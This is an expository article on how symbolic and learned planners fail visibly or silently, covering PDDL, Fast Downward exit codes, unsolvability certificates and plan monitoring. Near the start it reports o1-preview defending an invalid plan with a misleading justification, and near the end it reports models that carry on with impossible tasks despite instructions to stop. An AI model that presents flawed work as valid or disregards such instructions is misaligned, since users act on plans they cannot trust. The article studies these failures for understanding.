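# Loud and silent failure in symbolic and learned planners

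## Plans, planners and the two ways of failing

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. A plan might specify which block to move first or where to send each truck. For decades, programs found plans by working through the consequences of explicit rules. More recently, researchers have asked large language models, which produce text from patterns learned in training, to write plans directly. Both kinds of program sometimes fail, and not all failures look alike to the user.

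In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024) tested o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released about a week earlier, on block-stacking puzzles whose goals no sequence of moves can reach. One puzzle started from a tower of four blocks and asked for block c to sit on block d while block d sat on block c. The model correctly answered that no plan exists. For another impossible puzzle, it returned a supposed solution and argued that one goal condition, though false at the end, should count because it had been true at some point along the way. Unlike the first answer, this one leaves the reader with a plan that does not work and a reason to trust it. The paper mentions the odd justification as a curiosity and does not count how often such things happened. A rule-based program can settle the four-block puzzle by brute force. Four blocks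 and one hand allow only 125 arrangements, so the program can check them all and report failure when none meets the goal.

People often generalise from cases like these that older planners failed visibly, while learned planners produce convincing plans that make their failures hard to see. The puzzles only partly support this claim, since the same model gave both the candid answer and the misleading one. Testing the claim properly requires some terms, and a very small example can illustrate most of them.

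### A parcel from A to C

Three towns, A, B and C, lie along a line. One road joins A and B, and another joins B and C. A truck can use both roads in either direction. The truck and a parcel start at A, and the parcel must reach C.

This is a planning task. It consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of available actions, and a planner must find a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), a paper on repairing flaws in such tasks, uses the usual notation, ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F contains every fact that can be true or false ("the truck is at B"), A the actions, I the facts that are true at the start, and G the facts that must be true at the end. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Here the truck can be in three places and the parcel in four, counting the inside of the truck, so the task has twelve states.

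The domain model is the formal description of which actions exist, when each may be taken (its preconditions) and what each changes (its effects). Planners usually read it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain, a PDDL specification has a domain file, which defines the types of objects, their possible relationships and the actions, and a task file, which lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The delivery needs three actions: load, drive and unload. In PDDL, drive looks like this:

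```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - town)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

A truck can drive from one town to another only if it is in the first town and a road joins the two. Afterwards the truck is in the second town and no longer in the first. The action must delete the old location as well as add the new one, or the truck would be in two towns at once. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* when PRE(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and taking it turns *s* into (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*), where PRE(*a*) is the set of facts the action requires, DEL(*a*) the set it makes false, and ADD(*a*) the set it makes true.

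The obvious plan has four steps:

| Step | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel at A | Truck and parcel are both at A | Parcel is in the truck, no longer at A |
| Drive from A to B | Truck is at A; a road joins A and B | Truck is at B, no longer at A |
| Drive from B to C | Truck is at B; a road joins B and C | Truck is at C, no longer at B |
| Unload the parcel at C | Truck is at C; parcel is in the truck | Parcel is at C, no longer in the truck |

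A valid plan is one whose every step the domain model allows and whose last state meets the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, separate these two conditions. The plan "load, drive to C, unload" is not executable because its second step needs a road from A to C, and there is none. The plan "load, drive to B, drive to C" is executable but invalid because the parcel is still in the truck at the end. A plan that drives back and forth between A and B five times before going on to C is wasteful but valid.

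Two properties of planners follow from this definition. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid in the domain model, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Neither property is worth much without the other. For example, a program that never returned anything would be sound. Outside toy examples, even a complete planner can run out of time or memory. The benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues includes puzzles with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, on which they allowed each rule-based planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

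### Symbolic and learned planners

A symbolic planner, also called a classical planner, searches for a plan by applying the actions of an explicit domain model, state after state, until it reaches a state that meets the goal. It extends a sequence only with applicable actions, so any plan it returns is valid by construction, barring bugs in the program. Fast Downward, a widely used symbolic planner, solved all 600 of the standard block-stacking tasks that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave it, each in a fraction of a second. But somebody has to write the domain model first, and the planner makes no use of what the names in it mean. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string to see how much language models depend on familiar words. The change makes no difference to symbolic planners, for which "drive" could as well be "xq7". A symbolic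 planner therefore has no information about trucks, apart from its model, that it could use to detect that the model is wrong.

A learned planner is a trained model, most often a large language model, that produces a plan from patterns learned in training. It takes a task description in prose or PDDL and returns text. The description may state every precondition, but nothing in the process forces each step of the output to respect them, so the planner guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. Learned planners can still perform well. On Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, the best language model solved 245 and the best symbolic planner solved 234. But when a learned planner does make an error, it can be hard to see. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) traces some broken constraints to the way language models learn from ordinary prose, in which a step can seem logical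 even though it violates the physics of the problem. For example, "Drive the parcel to C" sounds reasonable even if no road leads to C.

In a separated architecture, different components generate, evaluate and carry out plans. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) implemented the first two parts by having o1-preview generate plans and an external verifier check each one. The verifier could send the errors it found back to the model for another attempt.

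### Loud and silent failure

A failure is loud when the recipient notices it without checking the plan. Examples include an error message, an expired time limit, an empty screen, or a plan that sends a truck to an unknown town. A failure is silent when a flawed plan arrives with no sign that anything is wrong.

Some evaluations of language models already record a similar distinction. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests the language model Qwen 2.5-72B on block-stacking tasks with increasingly scrambled wording. It counts refusals (empty responses or the agreed reply "NOPLAN") separately from invalid plans, which the model proposed but which failed formal verification. These categories do not match loud and silent failure exactly, because an invalid plan may be so absurd that anyone would spot it. The number of invalid plans is therefore an upper limit on how many of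 them are silent failures, and the true number depends on how many the readers spot.

A message that no plan exists is the correct answer when the task is impossible. For a solvable task it is an error, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a false abstention. This is a loud failure, since the user can see that there is no plan to carry out. But the user can't tell from the message that the task was solvable, and may abandon an achievable goal.

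A loud failure is not necessarily informative. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) points out that when an error in a domain model makes the goal unreachable, the planner produces no plan for the person debugging the model to inspect. Someone who can read a bad plan can at least see where it goes wrong. A loud failure keeps the user from acting on a mistake, but it may not make the model any easier to repair.

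Whether anyone notices a flaw depends on who receives the plan. A driver who works the route knows that the only way to C runs through B, and so notices the problem with the second step of "load, drive to C, unload" on first reading. A dispatcher in another country sees three sensible steps in a sensible order. Each compares the plan with their own mental picture of the region, and notices the flaw only if that picture includes the road through B. Researchers who work on explaining plans formally distinguish the system's model from the human's mental model, as *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* recounts, and some of them simplify the domain to suit users with different levels of expertise.

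Whether a failure is silent also depends on what the recipient sees. If the system shows only "delivery to C scheduled", even an experienced driver has no way to spot the error, and the failure is as silent for the driver as for the dispatcher. A recipient can also be a machine. In half of their experiments, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had language models act step by step in a simulator that checks each action before changing the state and ends the episode at the first inapplicable one. A missing road that a hurried reader overlooks would stop that simulator immediately.

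Engineers of dependable computer systems have long had terms for parts of the distinction between loud and silent failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis et al. (2004) distinguish signaled failures, which the system detects and reports with a warning, from unsignaled ones. They also describe inconsistent failures, which different users perceive differently, so that some may see correct service. Loud failure is broader than signaled failure because it includes plans that are obviously wrong even without a warning.

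In the same literature, "silent failure" means almost the opposite of what it means in planning. Avižienis et al. define a silent failure as one in which a system delivers no service at all, for example when it sends no messages. A fail-silent system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all of that kind. Brasileiro's *Constructing Fail-Controlled Nodes for Distributed Systems* (1995) describes how to build a fail-silent node from ordinary processors. Two processors run the same computation and compare results before the node sends any output. The node stops when it detects a failure, so the rest of the system receives either a correct output or none.

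Designers want components to be fail-silent because they can then trust any output that arrives. If broken components stop producing output, one working copy among several is enough. If components can fail in any way, surviving K failures takes 3K + 1 copies. Powell (1991), in *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems*, calls such components "fail-uncontrolled". A fail-silent planner returns a valid plan or nothing, so it is sound. Its failures are loud to a person waiting for a plan, though a program that uses the plan may need a time limit to detect them. What is called a silent failure in planning is the kind of failure that fail-silent hardware is designed to prevent.

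### Valid, accurate, wanted

So far, a flawed plan has meant an invalid one, but the four-step delivery plan can still go wrong even though every step is valid. Judging whether it is a good plan means asking three questions.

Whether a plan is valid in the model is the one question about it that a machine can settle. A validator, a program that simulates a plan step by step in a domain model and accepts or rejects it, needs only the plan, the task and the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave language models tasks in plain English and kept a PDDL version hidden. They used the hidden version to check whether each action was applicable and whether the plan reached the goal. Soundness guarantees only that the plans a planner returns are valid in the model.

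A valid plan can still fail if the model doesn't match the world. If a flood has closed the road between B and C, or the truck has fuel for only one leg and the drive action has no precondition about fuel, the plan is still valid under the model. A validator working from the same model accepts it, but the parcel gets only as far as B. Classical planning excludes this mismatch by definition. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, by Valmeekam and colleagues, describes classical planning problems as ones where "the planner already knows all relevant facts about the world". That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark, but a haulage firm has to check whether it is true.

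A plan can also fail because the goal as written isn't what the user wanted. The delivery goal specifies only that the parcel be at C, and the plan leaves the truck there overnight. If the user needed the truck back at A by evening, or meant that a particular person in C should have the parcel in hand, the plan has failed them even with an accurate map. Avižienis et al. describe the general case, in which a service complies with its specification but is still unacceptable to its users. They add that people sometimes recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure at all.

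Each of these flaws takes a different person to catch. Anyone with the domain model and a validator can find an invalid step. Finding the closed road takes someone who knows the region, and only the user can tell that the goal leaves out the truck's return. A sound symbolic planner rules out the first flaw but cannot detect the other two, so it passes them on in a valid plan. A learned planner can produce plans with all three, but it may have an advantage when the specification is incomplete. Corrêa and colleagues count handling such specifications among the strengths of language models, and a system trained on ordinary prose about trucks has at least been exposed to the idea that they need fuel.

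## How symbolic planners fail

A symbolic planner can stop at several points between reading its input and printing a plan, and at most of them it leaves a recognisable signal. Fast Downward is a convenient example because its developers have documented the signals. The program works in two stages. A translator reads the PDDL files and turns each general action into particular ones. In the delivery task, "drive" becomes four actions, because each of the two roads runs both ways. A search component then applies these actions, moving forward from the initial state through the possible states of the world, as Helmert (2006) describes in *The Fast Downward Planning System*. When either component stops, it leaves a number, the exit code, that a person or another program can read. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes*, a page of the planner's documentation, lists twenty of them. The following matter most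 here:

| Where the planner stops | Example | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | A bracket is missing, or the goal names a town that nobody declared | 30 or 31: malformed or invalid input |
| Starting the search | The task uses a feature that the chosen search method can't handle | 34: unsupported feature |
| Search, no states left | No road leads to C | 11: provably unsolvable |
| Search, method gives up | No road leads to C, and the method skips some states | 12: ended without a solution |
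| Search, limit reached | The task has hundreds of parcels | 22 or 23: out of memory or time |
| Search, program fault | The planner has a bug | 32: critical error |
| Plan found | The usual four steps | 0: success |

Every row except the last is a loud failure. Input errors are the easiest to repair because the planner reports them before planning starts, but a bad repair can cause a silent failure later. Suppose the parcel must reach C by six o'clock. A classical domain model has no clock, so a planner for classical tasks rejects a file that contains a deadline. The dispatcher's easiest remedy is to delete the deadline. The planner then returns a plan, and nothing in the output shows that the plan ignores the time. Some mistakes produce no error even at the start, such as typing B instead of C as the destination, because the file is still valid PDDL.

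### Running out of states, time or memory

If the road between B and C is removed from the task file, the planner reports that no plan exists. The search starts with the truck and the parcel at A. The truck can load the parcel or drive to B empty. After loading, it can drive the parcel to B, unload it there and return to A alone. Every other action leads back to a state the search has already seen. The search reaches six of the twelve states, with the truck at A or B and the parcel at A, at B or in the truck. In the other six, the truck or the parcel is at C. The goal holds in three of those, so the search never reaches a goal state.

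That report is a proof within the model, because the search tried every reachable state. Some search methods save time by skipping states. Enforced hill-climbing, for example, commits to the first state that looks closer to the goal and never goes back. Fast Downward's automated tests run several methods on one unsolvable task. The correct result is "unsolvable" for A*, which keeps untried states for later, but only "unsolved, incomplete" for enforced hill-climbing. The documentation is confusing on this point, since according to the *Exit Codes* page only hill-climbing currently uses code 11, which means that the task is unsolvable "with current bound". A user who had capped the plan at three steps could therefore get code 11 for the ordinary delivery, even with both roads open.

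A planner that hits a time limit has not shown whether a plan exists. With *k* parcels instead of one, the truck still has three possible places and each parcel has four, which makes 3 × 4^*k* states. Without the road to C, the planner can reach 2 × 3^*k* of them. That is 6 states for one parcel and about 412 trillion for thirty. At a million states a second, a search that tries every reachable state would need 13 years. Given half an hour, it stops with "out of time", although a person looking at the map can see that nothing can get to C. Real planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and would detect this dead end at once, but other tasks have dead ends that are much harder to recognise.

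The same message appears when plans exist. In the experiments of Corrêa and colleagues, the symbolic planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23 of 45 tasks in the Childsnack domain within its time and memory limits. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of them, and a validator confirmed the plans. At least 21 of the 22 tasks that Scorpion Maidu failed to solve therefore had plans. A timeout is a loud failure because it leaves the user with no plan to act on, but the user can't tell from it whether to wait longer, buy more memory or give up.

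Users can misread even the time limit. In *Newbe question about searches*, a thread in an online group, a user who had set a ten-hour limit asked why some searches had stopped with code 23. Someone replied that the planner was running a portfolio, a set of algorithms that share the time. An algorithm with a 1% share of ten hours gets six minutes.

Until Fast Downward's developers added separate exit codes in May 2013, a program that called the planner could not reliably tell an impossible task from a broken run. In *Revise exit status from search*, an entry on the planner's issue tracker, rpgoldman (2012) complained that the planner returned a non-zero code both when it had exhausted its search and when it had hit an error. A person at the screen saw a loud failure either way, but a script could separate the two cases only by parsing the printed messages, which the developers might change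 at any time.

### Proving that no plan exists

A planner can be wrong when it reports that no plan exists. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) lists software bugs, hardware faults and malice as possible causes. It also describes how the rules of the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it falsely reported a task there as unsolvable, which the organisers hoped would discourage guessing. Outside a competition, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Users can check a plan by applying its steps, but for a claim that no plan exists they had "no choice but to trust the planner blindly" (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*).

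The harm from a false report depends on what the user wanted to know. A dispatcher who is wrongly told that C is out of reach loses a delivery. But other users hope that no plan exists. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* points out that proving a forbidden state unreachable, a common task in system verification, amounts to proving that no plan leads there. An engineer might ask whether any sequence of operations opens a valve while the tank is under pressure. If the planner wrongly answers that none does, the engineer gets the same reassuring answer as for a safe plant. This is effectively a silent failure, although it falls outside the strict definition because the planner returns a false claim rather than a flawed plan.

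Eriksson and colleagues proposed that planners back up such claims with a certificate that a separate program can check. The idea rests on sets of states that no action can leave. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it, so the states with the box on that wall form such a set. The researchers call a set with this property inductive. A set *S* proves a task unsolvable if it meets three conditions:

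1. *I* ∈ *S*: the initial state is in the set.
2. *S* contains no goal state.
3. *S*[*A*] ⊆ *S*: any action applied to a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

A plan would have to start inside *S* and could never leave it, so it could never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has such a set, because the states reachable from the start always form one.

For the delivery without the second road, the planner could list the six states or use the short formula "the truck is not at C and the parcel is not at C" instead. The formula holds at the start and rules out the goal. The truck can't reach C because no road leads there, and the parcel can't be unloaded at C unless the truck is there. The verifier checks this action by action without repeating the search. The simpler formula "the parcel is not at C" would fail the third condition, because it allows a state in which the loaded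 truck is at C and can unload the parcel. With thirty parcels, the certificate needs 31 short clauses instead of 412 trillion states.

Certificates take time and memory to produce and check. Eriksson and colleagues tested two configurations of Fast Downward on a collection of unsolvable tasks. The planner had 30 minutes and the verifier four hours, each with 2 GiB of memory. Without writing certificates, one configuration detected 212 tasks as unsolvable. When it also had to write certificates, it produced 136, and the verifier finished checking 123. The figures for the other configuration were 223, 191 and 155. Every certificate that the verifier finished checking was valid, which is reassuring about this planner. But 42% of the tasks detected by the first configuration and 30% of those detected by the second had no verified certificate.

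*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) extends the method to tasks in which actions take time and overlap. Wang and Abdulaziz translate such a task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and use an existing program to search the network and produce a certificate. A faulty translation would yield a valid proof about the wrong task, so they also use a proof assistant to prove the translation correct. They note that certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP and PSPACE, two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different, are equal.

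Some planners are also supposed to find a plan with the lowest possible cost. If one returns a costlier plan, the plan still works, so the user has no reason to suspect that a better one exists. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, use a similar method to certify that a plan is optimal. Their certificate describes a set of state-cost pairs that includes every pair the planner can reach, and proves that the set contains no goal state below the claimed cost. They describe the certification of optimal plans as still in its infancy.

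All these certificates apply only to the task as written. If the road to C exists but the modeller forgot to list it, the certificate is still correct, but the parcel doesn't get delivered.

### Excuses

A proof that a task is unsolvable may satisfy a verifier but do little for a person who wants the task to work. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) criticizes unsolvability certificates because they do not help people understand why a task is unsolvable. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues had already approached the problem from the user's side in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010), after trouble with a real robot.

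The robot came from DESIRE, a German project that built a household robot around a general-purpose planner. Its sensors were often unreliable. For example, the vision system might fail to detect an object on a table. If the user's order required that object, the planner couldn't find a plan, because the object wasn't in its task description. Göbelbecker and colleagues remark that such a failure is not very hard to notice. They wanted the robot to tell the user what had gone wrong. This is a documented case of a symbolic planner failing loudly outside a benchmark, although the cause was in the vision system and the only symptom appeared in the planner.

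Their answer is an "excuse", a change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. An excuse may alter facts or add objects, but may not change any fact that contributes directly to the goal. Otherwise the easiest excuse for failing to deliver a parcel to C would be to place it at C in the initial state. An excuse is acceptable if no proper subset of its changes would make the task solvable. If several are acceptable, the planner can choose the one that minimizes a cost function.

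The delivery has two single-fact excuses. Adding a road from B to C would make the task solvable, and so would adding one directly from A to C. Either road can be one-way because the goal doesn't require the truck to return. A uniform cost function assigns both excuses the same cost, though a dispatcher would know immediately which road belongs on the map. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* describes this as a general weakness of repair by search, which treats every edit that makes the task solvable as equally likely. The paper tests whether language models can identify the more plausible edits.

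An excuse can be correct but unsatisfying. In one example, a robot in room 0 must get into room 1, which is locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, which is also locked, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. "If the door to room 1 were unlocked" is one such excuse, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key. The method therefore looks for what would have made each excuse unnecessary, working backwards until it finds no better excuse or starts going in a circle, as it does here.

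Göbelbecker and colleagues turn the search for an excuse into another planning task. They add artificial actions that change initial facts, allow these actions only before the first real one, and penalize them so heavily that the planner uses as few as it can. They tested the method on competition tasks from which they had randomly deleted facts and objects. A fast search that does not guarantee the lowest-penalty excuse took less than five seconds on every damaged logistics task. In a storage domain it took up to 774 seconds, and it found nothing within half an hour for the two largest tasks. The method changes only the initial state, because the possible changes to the actions are far more numerous. The method would therefore find no excuse if the modeller had forgotten to include the drive action.

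Excuses make a loud failure more useful, but also easier to silence. A dispatcher in a hurry might accept the suggested road from A to C and add it to the file, even though no such road exists. The planner would then return a two-town route that is valid according to the file, and the dispatcher would send out a truck that can't follow it.

### A low bridge on the road to C

If both original roads are restored but a bridge between B and C is too low for the truck, the planner still returns the usual four steps with exit code 0, because the model doesn't include height. As with the flooded road, the plan is valid but can't be carried out, since the truck gets past B and has to stop in front of the bridge.

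According to *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994), a plan is guaranteed to work only in worlds that fit the planner's input. The world with the low bridge fits the description of the initial state, since the truck is at A and both roads are there, but it doesn't fit the description of "drive", which lets any truck use any road.

A modeller who knew about the bridge could add a precondition:

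```
:precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                   (fits ?t ?from ?to))
```

The initial state would then list the stretches of road on which the truck fits, leaving out the one from B to C. The planner could again reach only six states and would again report that no plan exists. The truck and the bridge are the same as before, so whether the failure is loud or silent depends on one line of the model.

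In the basic form of PDDL used here, where preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, it is possible to predict which way an omission will push the planner:

| What the modeller leaves out | Effect on the planner | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact, such as a road | It misses plans that would work | No plan, or a detour |
| An action, or a fact that an action makes true | It misses plans that would work | No plan, or a detour |
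| A precondition, such as clearance | It accepts plans that don't work | A sound-looking plan that fails |
| A fact that an action makes false | It accepts plans that don't work | A plan that fails, sometimes an absurd one |

The error in the last row can cause failures that are loud to a reader. If driving doesn't remove the truck from its old location, the planner may have it drive to C and then load the parcel at A, because in the model the truck is in all three towns at once. A missing precondition usually leaves no such sign in the plan, which reads as it would if the road were clear.

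The table also suggests a way of writing safer models. With the precondition "fits", a forgotten entry makes the planner too cautious, and somebody complains. If the modeller instead listed the low bridges and forbade driving under them, a forgotten bridge would produce a bad plan. The cautious version takes more work, since a firm with 50 trucks and 1,000 two-way roads would need up to 100,000 entries for clearance alone. The reverse is true for the engineer who hopes that the valve can't open, because there the dangerous omission is a missing action.

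A faster computer or a better search algorithm would not fix the error, but a driver who knows the bridge may still catch it. A flight-planning experiment with pilots later tested that kind of review.

### Preconditions without end

Adding "fits" deals with only one bridge. The plan could also fail because the truck has a flat tyre, the driver is ill, or the ground at C is too soft to unload on. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, along with more other conditions than anyone could list. Even if someone wrote a very long list, the planner would need confirmation that each condition held, so the dispatcher would have to check the tyres, the ground and the driver's health before asking for a plan.

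Modellers deal with the problem by leaving things out. *Recent Advances in AI Planning* (Weld, 1999) lists the standard simplifications: actions happen instantly and have certain effects, nothing changes except through the agent's own actions, and the agent knows everything relevant. When any of these assumptions is false, the planner can produce a wrong plan with no sign of error. A flood that closes the road during the journey violates the assumption that only the agent changes things, and a parcel that somebody has already moved violates the assumption of complete knowledge.

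One response is to mark doubtful preconditions and effects in the model as merely possible. A conventional planner works as if all of these details will turn out well, while a planner for incomplete models looks for plans that fewer of them could spoil. If the clearance on the road to C were in doubt and a longer road avoided the bridge, such a planner could choose the longer road. This helps only with conditions that somebody suspected, so it would not help a modeller who had never heard of the bridge.

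Another response is to have a program learn the domain model. This avoids a human modeller's omissions, but the learned model can still contain errors. LatPlan learns a model this way and searches through it symbolically. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) describes how flaws in the learned model lead the search to plans that don't work, and notes that the system should operate without a teacher who could recognise them. The paper proposes estimating how plausible each state is and steering the search away from suspicious ones, which significantly improved the system's ability to find working plans. LatPlan's search is as symbolic as Fast Downward's, so a silent failure can happen without a language model or a human modeller's mistake.

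### Bugs in the planner

A program can implement a sound algorithm incorrectly. A bug can crash the planner, make it report a solvable task as impossible, or let it return a plan with a step that the model forbids. This last failure is silent, even though the plan violates the planner's own model. Researchers routinely run plan validators on the output, so an invalid plan goes unnoticed only if the validator also misses it.

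Fast Downward's developers found that they could miss even crashes, which should be the loudest of the three. malte (2012) warned in *scripts*, another entry on the issue tracker, that planner bugs could easily "slip through the cracks" because the experiment scripts did not distinguish certain crashes from ordinary failures to find a solution. He proposed checking that a planner that exits cleanly has produced either a plan or a statement that the task is unsolvable. He also worried that the code for catching crashes might hide them, and suggested that the planner print a fixed line at every clean exit, so that a missing line would reveal a crash. The developers closed the entry in 2013, once the new exit codes were in place.

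### Noticing the error on the way

In the ideal case that Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) describe in *AI Planning*, a robot or other machine follows a planner's plan and produces the desired result. The builders of early robots knew that a plan might not produce that result. Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, used a planner called STRIPS and a companion program called PLANEX, which carried out the plans and monitored their progress (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972).

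It relied on a triangle table, which records for each step of a plan which facts it needs and whether they come from the initial state or from an earlier step. From this table, PLANEX could work out what must be true at any point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson called each such set of facts a kernel. The delivery has five:

| Next step | Facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work |
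|---|---|
| Load at A | Truck at A, parcel at A, road A–B, road B–C |
| Drive to B | Truck at A, parcel in truck, road A–B, road B–C |
| Drive to C | Truck at B, parcel in truck, road B–C |
| Unload at C | Truck at C, parcel in truck |
| None | Parcel at C |

Before each action, PLANEX looks for the lowest row of such a table whose facts all hold, and takes the step that row prescribes. If the parcel slips off during loading, the top row still holds, so PLANEX loads the parcel again. If a colleague has already put the parcel in the truck, PLANEX skips the loading. If no row holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

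A flood on the road from B to C would make the first three rows false. A monitor that could detect the flood would stop the truck at the depot. But a robot can check only what its sensors reach, and from A the truck's sensors don't reach the far side of B. The truck sets out assuming the road is open and detects the water when it gets there. The planner's silent failure becomes loud only after the truck has driven half the route.

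With the low bridge, the method does worse. The truck tries to drive to C and fails. It is still at B with the parcel on board, and the road is still there, so all the facts in the third row hold and the rule prescribes driving to C again. A limit on the number of attempts would break the loop, but a new plan from the same model would again begin with the drive to C. The monitor can detect that the truck hasn't arrived but not why, because the table contains only facts from the model, which doesn't include height. The monitor also can't detect that a goal leaves something out, such as the truck's return to A, because the last row holds as soon as the parcel is at C.

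### How far the failures were visible

Symbolic planners typically failed visibly when they couldn't handle a request. The user had no plan to act on if a town was undeclared, a feature was unsupported, the search was exhausted or the time limit expired. The same was true when the DESIRE robot failed to see an object. The cause might still be obscure, and before 2013 a calling program might not have been able to tell an impossible task from an error.

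Symbolic planners can fail silently when their model allows actions that the world does not. The planner can return a plan that won't work, with the same exit code as for a good one. It is also hard to detect when a planner wrongly reports that a problem has no solution or that a plan is optimal. Obstacles missing from the model, such as a low bridge, can't occur on the standard benchmarks, so people who know planners mainly from benchmarks would see mostly loud failures.

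Planner logs can't show how common silent failures were elsewhere. A timeout is logged as code 23, but a plan that leaves a truck stuck at a bridge is logged as a success, and only the driver has a record of the failure.

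## Why learned planners return plans for impossible tasks

With the road from B to C removed, a symbolic planner stops because it has no states left to try. A language model has no such set of states to run out of and can always produce another word, so it can write out a plan even when no valid one exists.

### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the prompt and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A simple procedure picks one of the likely ones and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is

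P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on how well a token fits the text before it. None of them tests whether a truck can take a road.

Suppose the prompt lists only the road between A and B and asks for a plan to get the parcel to C. The answer might begin "Load the parcel at A. Drive to B. Drive to". The next token is then likely to be "C", because the prompt names C as the destination and delivery plans usually end at the destination. The missing road makes "C" less likely only to the extent that the model has learned in training to match truck moves to the listed roads. After "C", the model is likely to continue with "Unload the parcel".

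A symbolic planner with a complete search outputs "No plan exists" when its search ends without finding one. A language model may begin its answer with that sentence or with a step such as "Load the parcel", and the probability of each depends on its training on similar prompts. The model may still say that no plan exists, and for good reasons. This mechanism explains why nobody can rely on the model's answer, but it doesn't predict how often the answer will be wrong.

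Learned policies for robots and games have a similar problem. A policy is a trained function that takes the current situation and returns an action. A game-playing policy presses some button in every frame, even in a level that nobody can finish. Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, describes a policy that produces an action at every step of a run, whether or not the instruction makes sense. According to *RationalVLA* (2025), these models tend to take wrong actions when the instruction is defective. The paper adds a reject token so that a model can decline.

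A robot's response to an impossible instruction can be hard to interpret. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends navigation agents to find objects that aren't there, and notes that they can settle on a similar object or search forever. An endless search resembles a symbolic planner's timeout because somebody eventually notices it. A robot that stands still may have declined the task, or it may be unable to do it under any conditions. To distinguish these cases, *ConflictVLA-Bench* pairs each impossible instruction with a possible one from the same starting position.

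### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding text that leads to correct results. For the delivery, the model might write that the truck can reach B, that the only road from B leads back to A, and that the truck therefore cannot reach C. These sentences correctly prove that the task is impossible, and they also make "No plan exists" the likely continuation. A model can also abandon a bad plan in its intermediate text, before the user sees it.

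But the model generates the intermediate text by the same process as the answer. It can leave out a road, get the truck's location wrong, or label a task impossible after three failed attempts. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 improved greatly on earlier models but came with no guarantee about anything it generated.

Prompts that imitate a search don't provide one either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes three continuations of each partial plan, scores them and keeps the two best. The model does this six times, but dead ends in the two remaining plans are little evidence that the discarded ones would have failed too. Four models without reasoning training together recognised 2 of 40 impossible cases with this method. They also recognised 2 when asked plainly, using about one twenty-second of the tokens.

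### Tests on impossible tasks

The newest models that researchers appear to have tested on impossible tasks date from the first half of 2026, so how today's frontier models behave is an open question. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks from solvable ones. Each original task came with a fixed set of tools, which are functions a model can call, such as one for taking a payment. The researchers had three strong models solve the tasks, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

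The instructions told each model to judge feasibility first and to answer STOP if it lacked the tools. GPT-5.5, the best single model, still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, averaged over four collections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried on with 54.6%, although it completed more of the original tasks than GPT-5.5 (59.6% against 51.1%). On a collection of airline and retail tasks with long chains of tool calls, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99.1% of the time.

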